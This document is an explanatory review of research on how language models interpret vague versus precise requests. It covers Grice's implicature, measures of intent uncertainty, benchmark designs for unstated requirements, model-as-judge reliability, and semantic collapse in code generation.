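# How language models respond to vague and to precise requests

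## What makes a request underspecified or precise?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly. In a later stage called post-training, they use example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards to make it a useful assistant. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written "constitution" that describes the values and behavior it wants from them. A prompt is the text of a request to the assistant, along with any material sent with it.

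Prompts vary widely in how much they state. One person pastes in two pages of instructions, while another types "make this better." In both cases, the model has little beyond the text from which to infer what the person wants. Philosophers of language were studying how what people say can differ from what they intend long before chatbots existed.

### What people say and what they mean

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it. A driver beside a stranded car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply states only where a garage is, but the driver also gathers that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. Grice called this unstated meaning an implicature.

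Hearers can work out implicatures because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. Under Grice's cooperative principle, people fit each contribution to the purpose of the conversation at that point. The principle has four groups of maxims: Quantity (giving as much information as the purpose needs and no more), Quality (saying only what one believes and has evidence for), Relation (being relevant) and Manner (being clear, brief and orderly). If a passer-by tells a stranded driver about a nearby garage, the driver concludes that it is probably open, because mentioning a garage that the passer-by knew was shut would break the maxim of Relation.

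The same expectations apply when people ask for help with a task. Grice wrote that if someone mending a car needs four screws, they expect a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Most prompts are closer to this case than to small talk. The user's communicative intent, meaning whatever they want to convey or achieve with the message, may go well beyond its words.

Grice also listed what a hearer needs in order to work out an implicature: the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the supposition that both parties have all of this and know that they do. That supposition is the shakiest item when the hearer is a language model. A friend who hears "book the usual place" was there last time. And even a well-informed hearer may be left with several explanations that would each make the remark cooperative, so Grice accepted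 that some implicatures are indeterminate. (The rational speech act model, a later theory, turns this kind of reasoning into probabilities.)

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

"Draw a bat for my son's birthday card" is ambiguous because "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Keep the email short" is vague because, although forty words is short and nine hundred is not, there is no sharp boundary between them. Every word in "Suggest a gift for my mother" is clear enough, but the request leaves out the mother's tastes and the budget the user probably has.

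The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) makes the same distinctions. It treats borderline cases as the hallmark of vagueness. It illustrates underspecification with a person who has sisters in three cities and says they are visiting "one of my sisters". The listener does not know which sister, but the phrase has only one meaning. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, illustrates borderline cases with the price of coffee beans, which are expensive at $20 a pound and not at $1.50, but people struggle to say whether they are expensive at $9.25.

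Ambiguous, vague and incomplete requests need different remedies. A single question usually settles an ambiguity, because there are only a few possible readings. A vague word like "short" needs a standard, such as "under 100 words." An omission can be fixed only after someone notices that something is missing.

All three can leave a request underspecified in the sense that matters for language models. An underspecified request leaves out something the user cares about, so several different responses would fit its words. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term similarly, as the omission of essential requirements, where a requirement is one checkable property the user wants in the output. Huang also uses this broad sense. The encyclopedia uses a narrower one, treating ambiguity and underspecification as separate phenomena.

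By this definition, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a request is underspecified. In the encyclopedia's example, an order for filet mignon doesn't mention cooking, but the context makes clear that a diner wants the steak cooked and a butcher's customer wants it raw. Preferences matter too, so a user who asks for ten gift ideas to browse, with no budget in mind, may have left out nothing they care about. A request is precise, then, if nearly any response that fits its words would also fit the user's intent. Length is a poor guide to precision, since a long prompt can include many details that hardly matter to the user and still omit the one that does.

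### Intents as probabilities

For a prompt x and a possible intent i, P(i|x) is the probability that a person who sends x has intent i. A precise prompt concentrates the probability on a few closely related intents, and an underspecified one spreads it over many. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea, using z for the intent, and one of its examples is "Who won the race?"

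Suppose four races took place at the weekend and the person asking is equally likely to mean any of them. Entropy measures the spread:

H = −Σ P(i|x) log₂ P(i|x)

Each of the four races has probability 0.25 and contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the total is 2 bits, the amount of information in the answers to two evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. If one of the races was a famous final that everybody was watching, the probabilities might instead be 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The final then contributes about 0.04 bits and the other three about 0.07 each, for a total of about 0.24 bits. The context reduced the uncertainty without any change to the wording of the question. Naming the race would have had a similar effect.

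Entropy over intents measures how uncertain the intent is, but not how much that uncertainty matters. Vashurin and colleagues therefore define specification uncertainty as how much learning the intent is expected to improve prediction of the right answer. If four different runners won the four races, learning which race the person meant removes 2 bits of uncertainty about the answer. If the same runner won all four, it removes none, although the intents are as spread out as before. Asking about the intent is worthwhile only when different intents would change the response. Some uncertainty can remain even when the question is clear, as with "Who will win tomorrow's 100 meters final?"

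Researchers can't observe P(i|x) directly, so they estimate it or its effects, and the estimates are rough. Vashurin and colleagues compare a model's answers across possible clarifications of a prompt. They tested this on 1,971 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 1,141 of them ambiguous. Their score, computed with Google's small Gemma E2B model, ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one about 66% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, as did a standard measure of the model's total uncertainty that didn't use clarifications. The task was easier when the questions had been deliberately damaged, with the new score reaching 78% and the standard measure 73%.

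*CLAIM* (2026) decides when a model should ask for clarification by collecting answers to the same query from several models, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. It treats low entropy as a sign that the query is well specified. This can fail when models with the same tendencies agree on an answer even though the people asking would have meant different things.

### Users who have not decided

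Sometimes the user has not yet formed an intent for the model to find. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, and the user feels that it is wrong but cannot say why. When asked what tone they want, they don't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The user realizes only after several more turns that they want something emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

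Another user might have known from the start what tone they wanted but typed the same opening request, leaving the tone out. The neutral draft would have missed what that user wanted. They could also have answered the question about tone. The undecided user had not yet settled on a tone for the model to miss, though a draft could still help or hinder them in choosing one.

Kim and colleagues represent an intent as a set of requirements that grows during the conversation. Someone who wants a poem with an animal in it can't ask for a pet until a draft about a dog makes them realize they want one. The formal version assumes that users already had the preference without knowing it, and that they never drop a preference once they discover it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and form an intent from what the assistant shows them, which gives the assistant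 more influence over the outcome. For these users, P(i|x) can at best describe what they might come to want, and the model's own drafts may shift it.

### One toast, three prompts

Suppose Maya has to speak at her sister's wedding. She could type "Write me a wedding toast," but that request doesn't tell the model who is speaking or about whom.

She could add some facts: "Write a three-minute toast for my sister Leila's wedding to Tom. They met on a delayed train. He's a nurse and she runs a bakery." These details rule out many toasts, but they still allow a comic one about trains, a sentimental one about fate, or a respectable one about two people who work unsociable hours.

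Or Maya could state the point she wants to make: "Leila has spent ten years looking after our whole family and has never let any of us look after her. Tom is the first person she has allowed to do it. I want the guests to understand why I'm so grateful to him, and I don't want Leila to sound like a victim. Use the train story only if it helps." This leaves the wording, the order and the jokes open, but that doesn't make the request underspecified if Maya has no strong views on them.

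Suppose the five-word prompt produces a polished toast about love as a journey, with a good joke and a graceful ending. A guest who knew nothing of Maya's plans might think it excellent. Apparent quality is how good an output looks to a reader or judge who, like this guest, does not know what the user meant. Fidelity to intent is how closely the output matches what the user meant, and here it is close to zero because the toast leaves out Maya's point. A clumsy toast that conveys her gratitude to Tom has high fidelity but may not impress anybody else.

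The prompt that gives the facts is the most likely to produce a toast that misleads a judge. With the right names, the bakery and the delayed train, the toast looks personal, but it can dwell on the train and miss what Maya wanted to say. To notice this, the judge needs a full statement of her point. Her most detailed prompt would work, even for scoring drafts written from the shorter ones. If she hadn't yet worked out her point, no such statement would exist, and the judge could assess little more than how good the toast seemed.

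### Why people leave things out

Leaving things out is normally sensible. Putting thoughts into words takes effort, as Huang notes in reviewing the linguistics, and people who share a situation and a history can rely on each other to fill the gaps. They do the same with language models, with which they have much less in common. When Huang asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "When did we become a unified country?", it answered for the United States. A German asked the same question by another German would have understood it to mean Germany.

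Even when a user knows that the model lacks context, supplying it takes work. The same problem arises in software, where a formal specification states exactly what a program must do. Writing a complete specification for a messy real-world application is often harder than writing the program, according to *The Specification Spectrum*, a blog post hosted by Imperial College London. Similarly, by the time Maya has explained exactly what she wants to say, she has written a good part of the toast.

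Some needs are hard to put into words, as librarians knew well. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) distinguishes four levels of need. A visceral need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction, becomes a conscious but ill-defined need, then a formalized need that the person can state, and finally a compromised need, recast to suit what the person thinks the library can deliver. The librarian hears the compromised version and has to work backwards. Taylor took it as a truism that inquirers "seldom ask at first for what they want," drawing on long interviews with specialist librarians but no figures on how often this happens.

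Their opening questions were often very specific, which complicates the contrast between vague and precise requests. One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. Another asked whether a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents. Such requests look precise, but they concentrate P(i|x) on the wrong intent.

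Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, argued that people search because they have noticed something wrong or missing in what they know, an "anomalous state of knowledge," and in general cannot specify what would fix it because they lack that knowledge. Search systems of the time looked for the document that most closely resembled the request, which works only if the person can describe the answer in advance. In their design study, Belkin and colleagues judged that this approach suited two of 35 people. They proposed that systems work from a description of the person's problem instead. Taylor had already noticed that inquirers who could not define what they wanted could usually explain why they needed it.

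## How can we tell whether a model has followed a specific intent?

A judge who sees only Maya's five-word prompt can't mark a toast down for failing to thank Tom, because the prompt doesn't mention him. Real conversations rarely include the full statement of intent that a judge needs, so researchers usually start from a request whose full meaning they already know.

### Remove details and score against the full request

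Researchers take a fully specified request q, delete or blur part of it to make a reduced version qᵣ, and give both to the same model. They then score both answers against q. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, write the effect as an average paired difference:

Δ = average over all q of [S(a(qᵣ); q) − S(a(q); q)]

Here a(q) is the answer to the full request, a(qᵣ) is the answer to the reduced one, and S(a; q) is the score of an answer a against q. Scoring a(qᵣ) against qᵣ instead of q would give the model full marks for satisfying the reduced request. Comparing the two scores within each task keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from distorting the result. A negative Δ means the model did not fully make up for the missing information.

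In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this method to agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. On one set of tasks, with three attempts at each, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once on every full task, on 60.5% of tasks with one detail removed, and on 38.7% with two removed. It succeeded on every full task because the researchers kept only tasks that it and two other models could solve.

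Deleting a detail can also produce a clear request for something else. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users. Pu and colleagues therefore ran each reduced task several times. They classed a task as critical if every run failed, benign if every run succeeded with the same outcome, and divergent if some runs succeeded and the outcomes varied. If every run failed in the same way, a model judge checked whether the agent had completed a new, valid task. Of 233 reduced office tasks, they classed 146 as critical, 54 as divergent, 15 as benign and 18 as new tasks.

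Editing a request changes its wording as well as its content. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split full instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Average scores fell from 90% to 65%. As a control, they also gave models all the pieces at once in a bulleted list. If a model does well with the list but badly in the conversation, the rewording didn't cause the poor performance. The simulated user eventually supplies everything the task needs, so the 25-point drop measures the harm of learning details late, which may differ from the harm of never learning them.

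### Check the requirements one by one

Researchers can write the intent as a list of requirements, state some in the prompt, withhold the others and check the answer against all of them. This shows which requirements the answer missed, which a single score doesn't. A script can check a word limit, as in the IFEval benchmark, but a person or a model has to judge whether a toast thanks somebody. Yang and colleagues used checks like these to study omitted requirements.

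In an invented example, Maya has ten requirements for a toast. The prompt in which she gives the facts includes five of them: the toast should last about three minutes, speak as Leila's sister, get the names right, get the jobs right, and say nothing false about how the couple met. She leaves out the other five. The toast should say that Leila has looked after the family for ten years, that she never let them look after her, and that Tom is the first person she has allowed to do it. It should also thank him and avoid making Leila sound like a victim. Researchers generate 20 toasts from this prompt and 20 from one that states all ten requirements.

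| Requirements met, on average (invented numbers) | Prompt with five stated | Prompt with all ten stated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five stated in both prompts | 98% | 96% | +2 points |
| The five stated only in the full prompt | 24% | 90% | −66 points |
| All ten | 61% | 93% | −32 points |

A judge who checked only the five stated requirements would score the shorter prompt slightly higher. On the full list, it scores 32 points lower (Δ = −0.32). The model followed the instructions it received, and the whole loss comes from the requirements Maya left out.

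The 24% doesn't show that the model inferred anything, either. A toast can avoid making Leila sound like a victim simply by never mentioning her years of caring for her family. If all 20 toasts passed that check this way, they would account for 20 of the 24 points. The average also gives thanking Tom the same weight as getting the names right, and Maya would probably weight them differently.

### Count the readings

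Without a full specification, researchers can still measure how consistently a model interprets a prompt by sending it many times and counting the distinct readings in the outputs. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, did this with programming tasks, grouping programs that gave the same result on every test input. If all the samples fell into one group, they concluded that the model had settled on one reading and called this semantic collapse.

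One study tested three models on short Python exercises rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. With 10 samples per task, the models gave only one reading on 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 samples, the range was 24% to 62%.

The rates fell because more samples uncover rarer readings. If a model produces a different reading with probability p, the chance of missing it in k independent samples is (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.26 and k = 10, that chance is about 5%, so ten matching programs are weak evidence that the model produces only one reading. For a reading that appears 1% of the time, it takes about 300 samples to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

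A model that settles on one reading of a request may have the right one, or it may be consistently wrong. Counting readings only measures how much the model's interpretation varies. To separate harmless collapse from harmful collapse, Richter and Papadakis therefore had to go back to the benchmark's own tests, which record the intended behavior.

### Change one detail of the intent

If a model is following an intent, changing the intent should change the output to match. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the same questions for different users, such as a complete beginner and an expert. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance to that user. The gap between the best-served and worst-served users tended to be larger when the users differed in the length or level of detail they wanted, or in gender or age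 group.

The edit has to be small, or nobody can say what caused the change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a model to verify that only one value has changed. Replacing "48" with "48 of her closest friends" fails the check because it adds information.

Outputs also vary when nothing important has changed, so *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effect of a targeted edit with the effect of a harmless paraphrase. In tests on a small model, an edit chosen to have a strong effect could be distinguished from the paraphrases on all five measures. Raising a patient's age by one year could be distinguished on only one, and only barely (p = 0.046). Similarly, if Maya decided to celebrate the bakery instead of thanking Tom, the point of the toast should change. If the toast still thanked Tom but had new jokes, the difference could be ordinary variation.

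### Do models notice that something is missing?

Other tests measure whether models can recognize an underspecified text at all. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, AmbiEnt, which has 1,645 pairs of sentences, about 35% of them ambiguous. Annotators marked whether the first sentence in each pair makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open, and gave more than one label when the answer depended on the reading. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" makes "The cat was not hit by a car" false if the speaker is breaking bad news, but leaves it open if the speaker is only worried.

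When GPT-4 had to write out the possible readings of a sentence, crowdworkers accepted its answers for 32% of a sample of examples, compared with about 90% for the readings in the dataset. It scored 63% on true-or-false questions about what the sentences could mean, where guessing would score 50%. Its answers were also contradictory for 76% of pairs of readings, because it marked as true both that the sentence could have either meaning and that each meaning was the only possible one.

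Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, built DUST, a dataset that pairs 2,123 underspecified sentences with fuller versions, such as "Don't spend too much" with "Don't spend too much cash." They put each pair into a text that labeled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified, and tested whether a model gave the text a higher probability when the labels were correct than when they were swapped. The best model, Mistral 7B, did so 74% of the time and Llama 2 65% of the time, where chance was 50%.

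A second experiment dropped the labels. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope," either man could have the telescope, so a model should favor one continuation only slightly over the other. It should favor one more strongly after a clarified sentence. Wildenburg and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in any model. Some models could identify underspecified sentences when the prompt raised the subject, but this ability didn't carry over to how they continued the text.

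*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged more than half of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But they were worse at recognizing clear questions, so part of that success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 did the opposite, recognizing around 90% of the clear questions and only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer the questions, models typically did so more than 95% of the time. All ten models date from April 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

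Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, tested ten models to find one that could classify questions as underspecified or fully specified. The best, the small Qwen3-4B, was right on 71% of 855 questions, about half of them underspecified, and on 77% of 150 that an expert had checked. These error rates matter for any study that relies on a model to identify underspecified prompts. The tasks here differ too much from AmbiEnt and DUST for a comparison to show how far models have improved.

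### Give the judge the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues also tested what happens when judges learn more about the user. From 3,580 queries in five benchmark datasets, they kept the 1,881 that three models all labeled as needing more context. Models then generated a hypothetical context for each query, written as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one answer might be that the user has hypertension.

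In one comparison, only the judges received the context, and the answers stayed the same. Agreement among model judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Their preferred model changed in all three pairs, although one pair had been almost tied without the context. Without it, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%, and with it they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%.

The context affected human judges much less. Their agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and they kept the same favorite in every pair. The human comparison used only 100 queries per pair. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check the stated constraints one by one, which magnifies small differences between answers, while people often call a tie if both answers are good enough.

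The reversals were larger when the answering models also received the context. Without any context, human judges preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When the models and judges both had the context, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. The answers had also changed, so this reversal can't be attributed entirely to better-informed judging. Judges with context were also 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to justify a verdict by style, tone or other surface qualities.

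When 251 people checked a sample of the invented contexts, they considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic. Still, even a realistic context may not match what the person who typed the query meant.

### When the judge is a model

Model judges are cheap, but Malaviya and colleagues cite earlier findings that these judges give higher ratings to longer answers and to their own. For this reason, their panels left out the two models under comparison. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 model judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, with nothing to compare each response against. The ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, which would make it hard to tell a toast that follows the request from one that is only polished.

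More exact criteria help a judge tell whether a model has followed a specific intent. A judge with a vague criterion has to settle on one meaning, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make verdicts more consistent. For example, "Does the toast thank Tom for looking after Leila?" is a better question for a judge than "Is this a good toast?"

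Model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, so their verdicts should be compared with people's. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) had four model judges rate answers to underspecified questions about images. It reports strong agreement among the judges (0.867, where 1 is perfect) and a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. Most of the discrepancies came from superficial keyword matching or leniency. A judge with these faults might pass any toast that contained the word "grateful." Having the judge quote the passage that meets each requirement would expose some of these errors.

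Checking a model's judgments against people's ratings can mislead if the raters must choose one rating where two would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. They recommend letting raters mark every rating they find reasonable.

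### Are the vague prompts realistic?

Deleting words from a careful request may not produce what a hurried person would have typed. Queries made from templates are especially stiff. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a dataset of questions about tables, has a model rewrite its template queries in more natural language, and bans certain words so that the rewriting doesn't restore the missing detail.

Wen and colleagues started from real conversations instead. They compared the first and last versions of queries that three junior researchers had revised after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained new information, usually about scope, terminology or preferences. They then had a model remove the same kinds of information from complete queries. GPT-4o correctly distinguished the resulting queries from the researchers' first attempts 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another,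 close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two team members also checked the benchmark queries by hand and revised some.

This is a good check, although three researchers are a narrow sample and a person might spot differences that GPT-4o missed. A final query may also overstate the user's original intent by including something they wanted only after reading the first answer, as it would for the undecided users Kim and colleagues describe.

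### When the "intended" answer is arbitrary

One of the Python exercises that Richter and Papadakis examined asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number, a restriction missing from the task description. The benchmark therefore counted the model's failure to guess an unstated requirement as a programming error.

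Question-answering benchmarks have the same fault. For "Who is the richest club in the championship?", GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the answer key listed Manchester City. Using their classifier, Huang and colleagues estimate that 16% to 53% of the questions in four well-known datasets are underspecified, though the classifier's error rate makes these figures rough. Rewriting the underspecified questions to fit the answer key raised GPT-4o's score on one dataset from 37% to 57%. Huang and colleagues treat this gain as an upper bound because the model that rewrote the questions was given the key. Huang had earlier warned that training on such questions could also penalize models for plausible answers.

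This problem affects the paired difference less, because both answers are graded against the same key. But if the key is so arbitrary that the model fails even with the full request, removing details can't lower its score any further, and Δ understates the harm. Researchers can rewrite such questions, accept every answer that fits a reasonable reading, or drop them. For a personal request like Maya's, the best key would be a list of requirements that Maya wrote before she saw any drafts.

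## What do models do with what a prompt leaves out?

A model that receives an incomplete request can ask about the gap, point it out or fill it. Usually it fills the gap without comment, supplying a choice that the prompt did not make. Users seem to rely on this more than they used to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compared task prompts from 2023 and 2025 and found that the share leaving the content of the request implicit rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Longer conversations explain part of the rise, since earlier messages supply context, but the share also rose among opening prompts, from about 32% to 45%.

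### Leaving out half of the requirements

Yang and colleagues measured which requirements models meet even when the prompt omits them. They chose three tasks that companies build products around: advising travelers, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task they drew up 20 requirements, such as warning travelers about the weather. Of the 60 requirements, 21 came from developers' published prompts, 14 from brainstorming by GPT-4o, and 25 from GPT-4o's analysis of smaller models' mistakes. They kept a requirement from GPT-4o only if at least one of three annotators thought it important.

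Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and omitted the rest. The researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement appeared in ten of 20 prompts. Three models answered 100 test inputs per task, and a script or a model judge checked the answers against all 20 requirements. In a sample of 1,095 verdicts, 95.6% matched a human's.

Omitting a requirement from the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93.1 points. But in 41.1% of cases, a model still met the unstated requirement on at least 98% of the inputs.

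| Type of requirement | Number | Cases where models almost always met it unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 24 | 22.9% |
| From developers' prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From models' mistakes | 25 | 21.5% |
| All | 60 | 41.1% |

Models were best at meeting unstated requirements about format. For example, they often opened with a summary or avoided special characters without being told to. Yang and colleagues attribute this to post-training. The 70.7% figure for format is based on only five requirements.

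Conditional requirements were much harder. A model can warn about the monsoon only if it detects that the trip falls in the rainy season. The 22.9% may be too high, because the model judges counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply.

The overall figure of 41.1% depends heavily on where the requirements came from. Models naturally tend to miss requirements that researchers find by studying models' mistakes. A list taken entirely from developers' prompts would have given 65.2%. The 41.1% therefore describes this list and is not a general rate at which models guess what people leave out. The 65.2% also suggests that developers write many instructions for things the model would have done anyway. They seldom write conditional instructions, which made up only about 14% of the requirements in their prompts.

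### The guesses are unstable

A model that met an unstated requirement under one prompt often missed it under another. Yang and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in which requirements they stated, and found that success on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated ones. Conflicts between requirements caused some of this variation. When the researchers excluded conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones. For example, whether a model gave safety advice for people traveling alone varied widely with the other instructions in the prompt, though none of those instructions conflicted with giving it.

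Updating a model can also change how it handles requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most behavior stayed the same or improved, but the models' success rate fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that a reader could skim. A developer who hadn't asked for skimmable text because the model already produced it would have had no instruction in the prompt to preserve it.

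Such failures are easy to overlook. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model breaks it in half of those cases, one output in ten has the problem. A developer would have to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and would also have to recognize it.

Yang and colleagues published the final version of their paper in July 2026, but the models in their main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest, OpenAI's o3-mini, guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 did, so later models may well guess more. They repeated the experiments on health advice and lesson planning and found the same patterns, including with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. On those tasks, however, only 25.1% of the unstated requirements were ones that models met almost every time.

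In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simulated tasks based on actions that an iPhone can perform. Each task had requirements that a user would expect the model to meet but wouldn't state. For instance, someone who says "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want to lose the only copy of a current project. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model would succeed on everyday requests. Still, even the best models of early 2026 sometimes missed unstated requirements.

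### Why not state everything?

If models guess unreliably, the obvious remedy is to state every requirement. Yang and colleagues tried this too. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. (A later section covers the limits on following many instructions.)

About 11% of all pairs of requirements conflicted. For example, asking for a code explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe error handling, or the reverse. But conflict doesn't explain every loss. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points in the prompts with many requirements, although no other instruction obviously conflicted with that one.

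This makes it worth choosing which requirements to state. Prompt optimizers are programs that rewrite a prompt, usually by testing many versions and keeping the one that scores best. On the 19-requirement prompts, two existing optimizers raised Llama 3.3's scores by an average of 2.8 points on two tasks but lowered them by 1.1 points on travel advice. Neither scored outputs against the full list of requirements, so Yang and colleagues built two that did. One, a modified version of the existing optimizer COPRO, rewrote the prompt freely and raised scores by 5.8 points on average. The other searched for the best combination of requirements to include, which raised scores by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

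The switching optimizer removed 77.0% of the format requirements, compared with 52.8% of all requirements, which fits the finding that models often get format right unprompted. The accuracy gains are less impressive than their averages make them look. Both optimizers gained less than a point on travel advice, and the original COPRO came within 0.2 points of the modified version on code explanation once it had the same budget of $5 per run. The shorter prompts may be more useful than the accuracy gains, at least until an update changes the model's defaults.

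### One wrong reading, repeated

Yang and colleagues changed the prompt or the model between measurements, whereas Richter and Papadakis kept both fixed and sent the same programming task repeatedly. Many researchers had assumed that an underspecified task would produce programs that behave differently from one another, and had built tools on that assumption to detect unclear tasks.

The exercise about finding the maximum of a mixed list shows how this can fail. Take the list [4, 9.5, "pear", 7]. Its maximum could be 9.5, the largest number; 7, the largest whole number; or "pear", if the program compares words alphabetically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number.

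Running two programs on the same inputs shows that they follow different readings of a request only if the inputs are well chosen. A program that returns the largest number and one that returns the largest whole number both give 9 on [4, 9, "pear"]. Their outputs differ only when the largest number in the list is not whole.

Richter and Papadakis call semantic collapse benign if the interpretation a model repeats is the intended one, and detrimental if it isn't. If the exercise's author had wanted the largest number, Claude's programs would have been correct and the collapse benign. The programs would have been identical either way, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the collapse was benign or detrimental.

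In the experiments, a collapse counted as detrimental if all the sampled programs behaved identically and all failed the benchmark's tests. The researchers used three benchmarks: MBPP (beginners' exercises), HumanEval (short functions) and LiveCodeBench (competition problems). They compared the original descriptions with deliberately unclear versions from two earlier studies that Papadakis had co-written. These are the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with ten samples per task:

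| Benchmark and type of change | Detrimental collapse, original | Detrimental collapse, changed |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, made ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, made incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, made contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, made underspecified | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, made underspecified | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Across all three models tested, the rate on MBPP rose from between 10% and 16% to between 23% and 55%.

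LiveCodeBench's rate hardly changed, probably because its descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that restore some of the missing detail. HumanEval has such examples too, and its rate rose less than MBPP's in absolute terms. LiveCodeBench's high starting rate also shows a weakness in the measure. Competition problems are hard, so a model may interpret one correctly and still repeat the same faulty solution, which counts as detrimental collapse. The tests for the contradictory MBPP exercises still enforce one of two incompatible demands, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. The ambiguous and incomplete exercises are better evidence that models settle on one interpretation when several are possible, though their tests may also enforce an arbitrary choice.

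### How many matching answers are enough?

As the previous section explained, k independent samples all miss a reading of probability ε with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the number of samples has to be at least

k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

rounded up to a whole number. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is −2.996 / −0.105 ≈ 28.4, so 29 samples. It is the same 29 as for the developer reading outputs, because both are waiting for something that happens one time in ten. If all 29 programs match, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that other readings make up no more than 10% of what the model would produce.

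Greater certainty is expensive. Generating one program for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $1.30. The 300 samples per task needed for ε = 1% would cost over $391.

A model could write the same program 300 times and still have misunderstood the task, so regenerating an answer several times and getting the same result doesn't show that the model understood the request.

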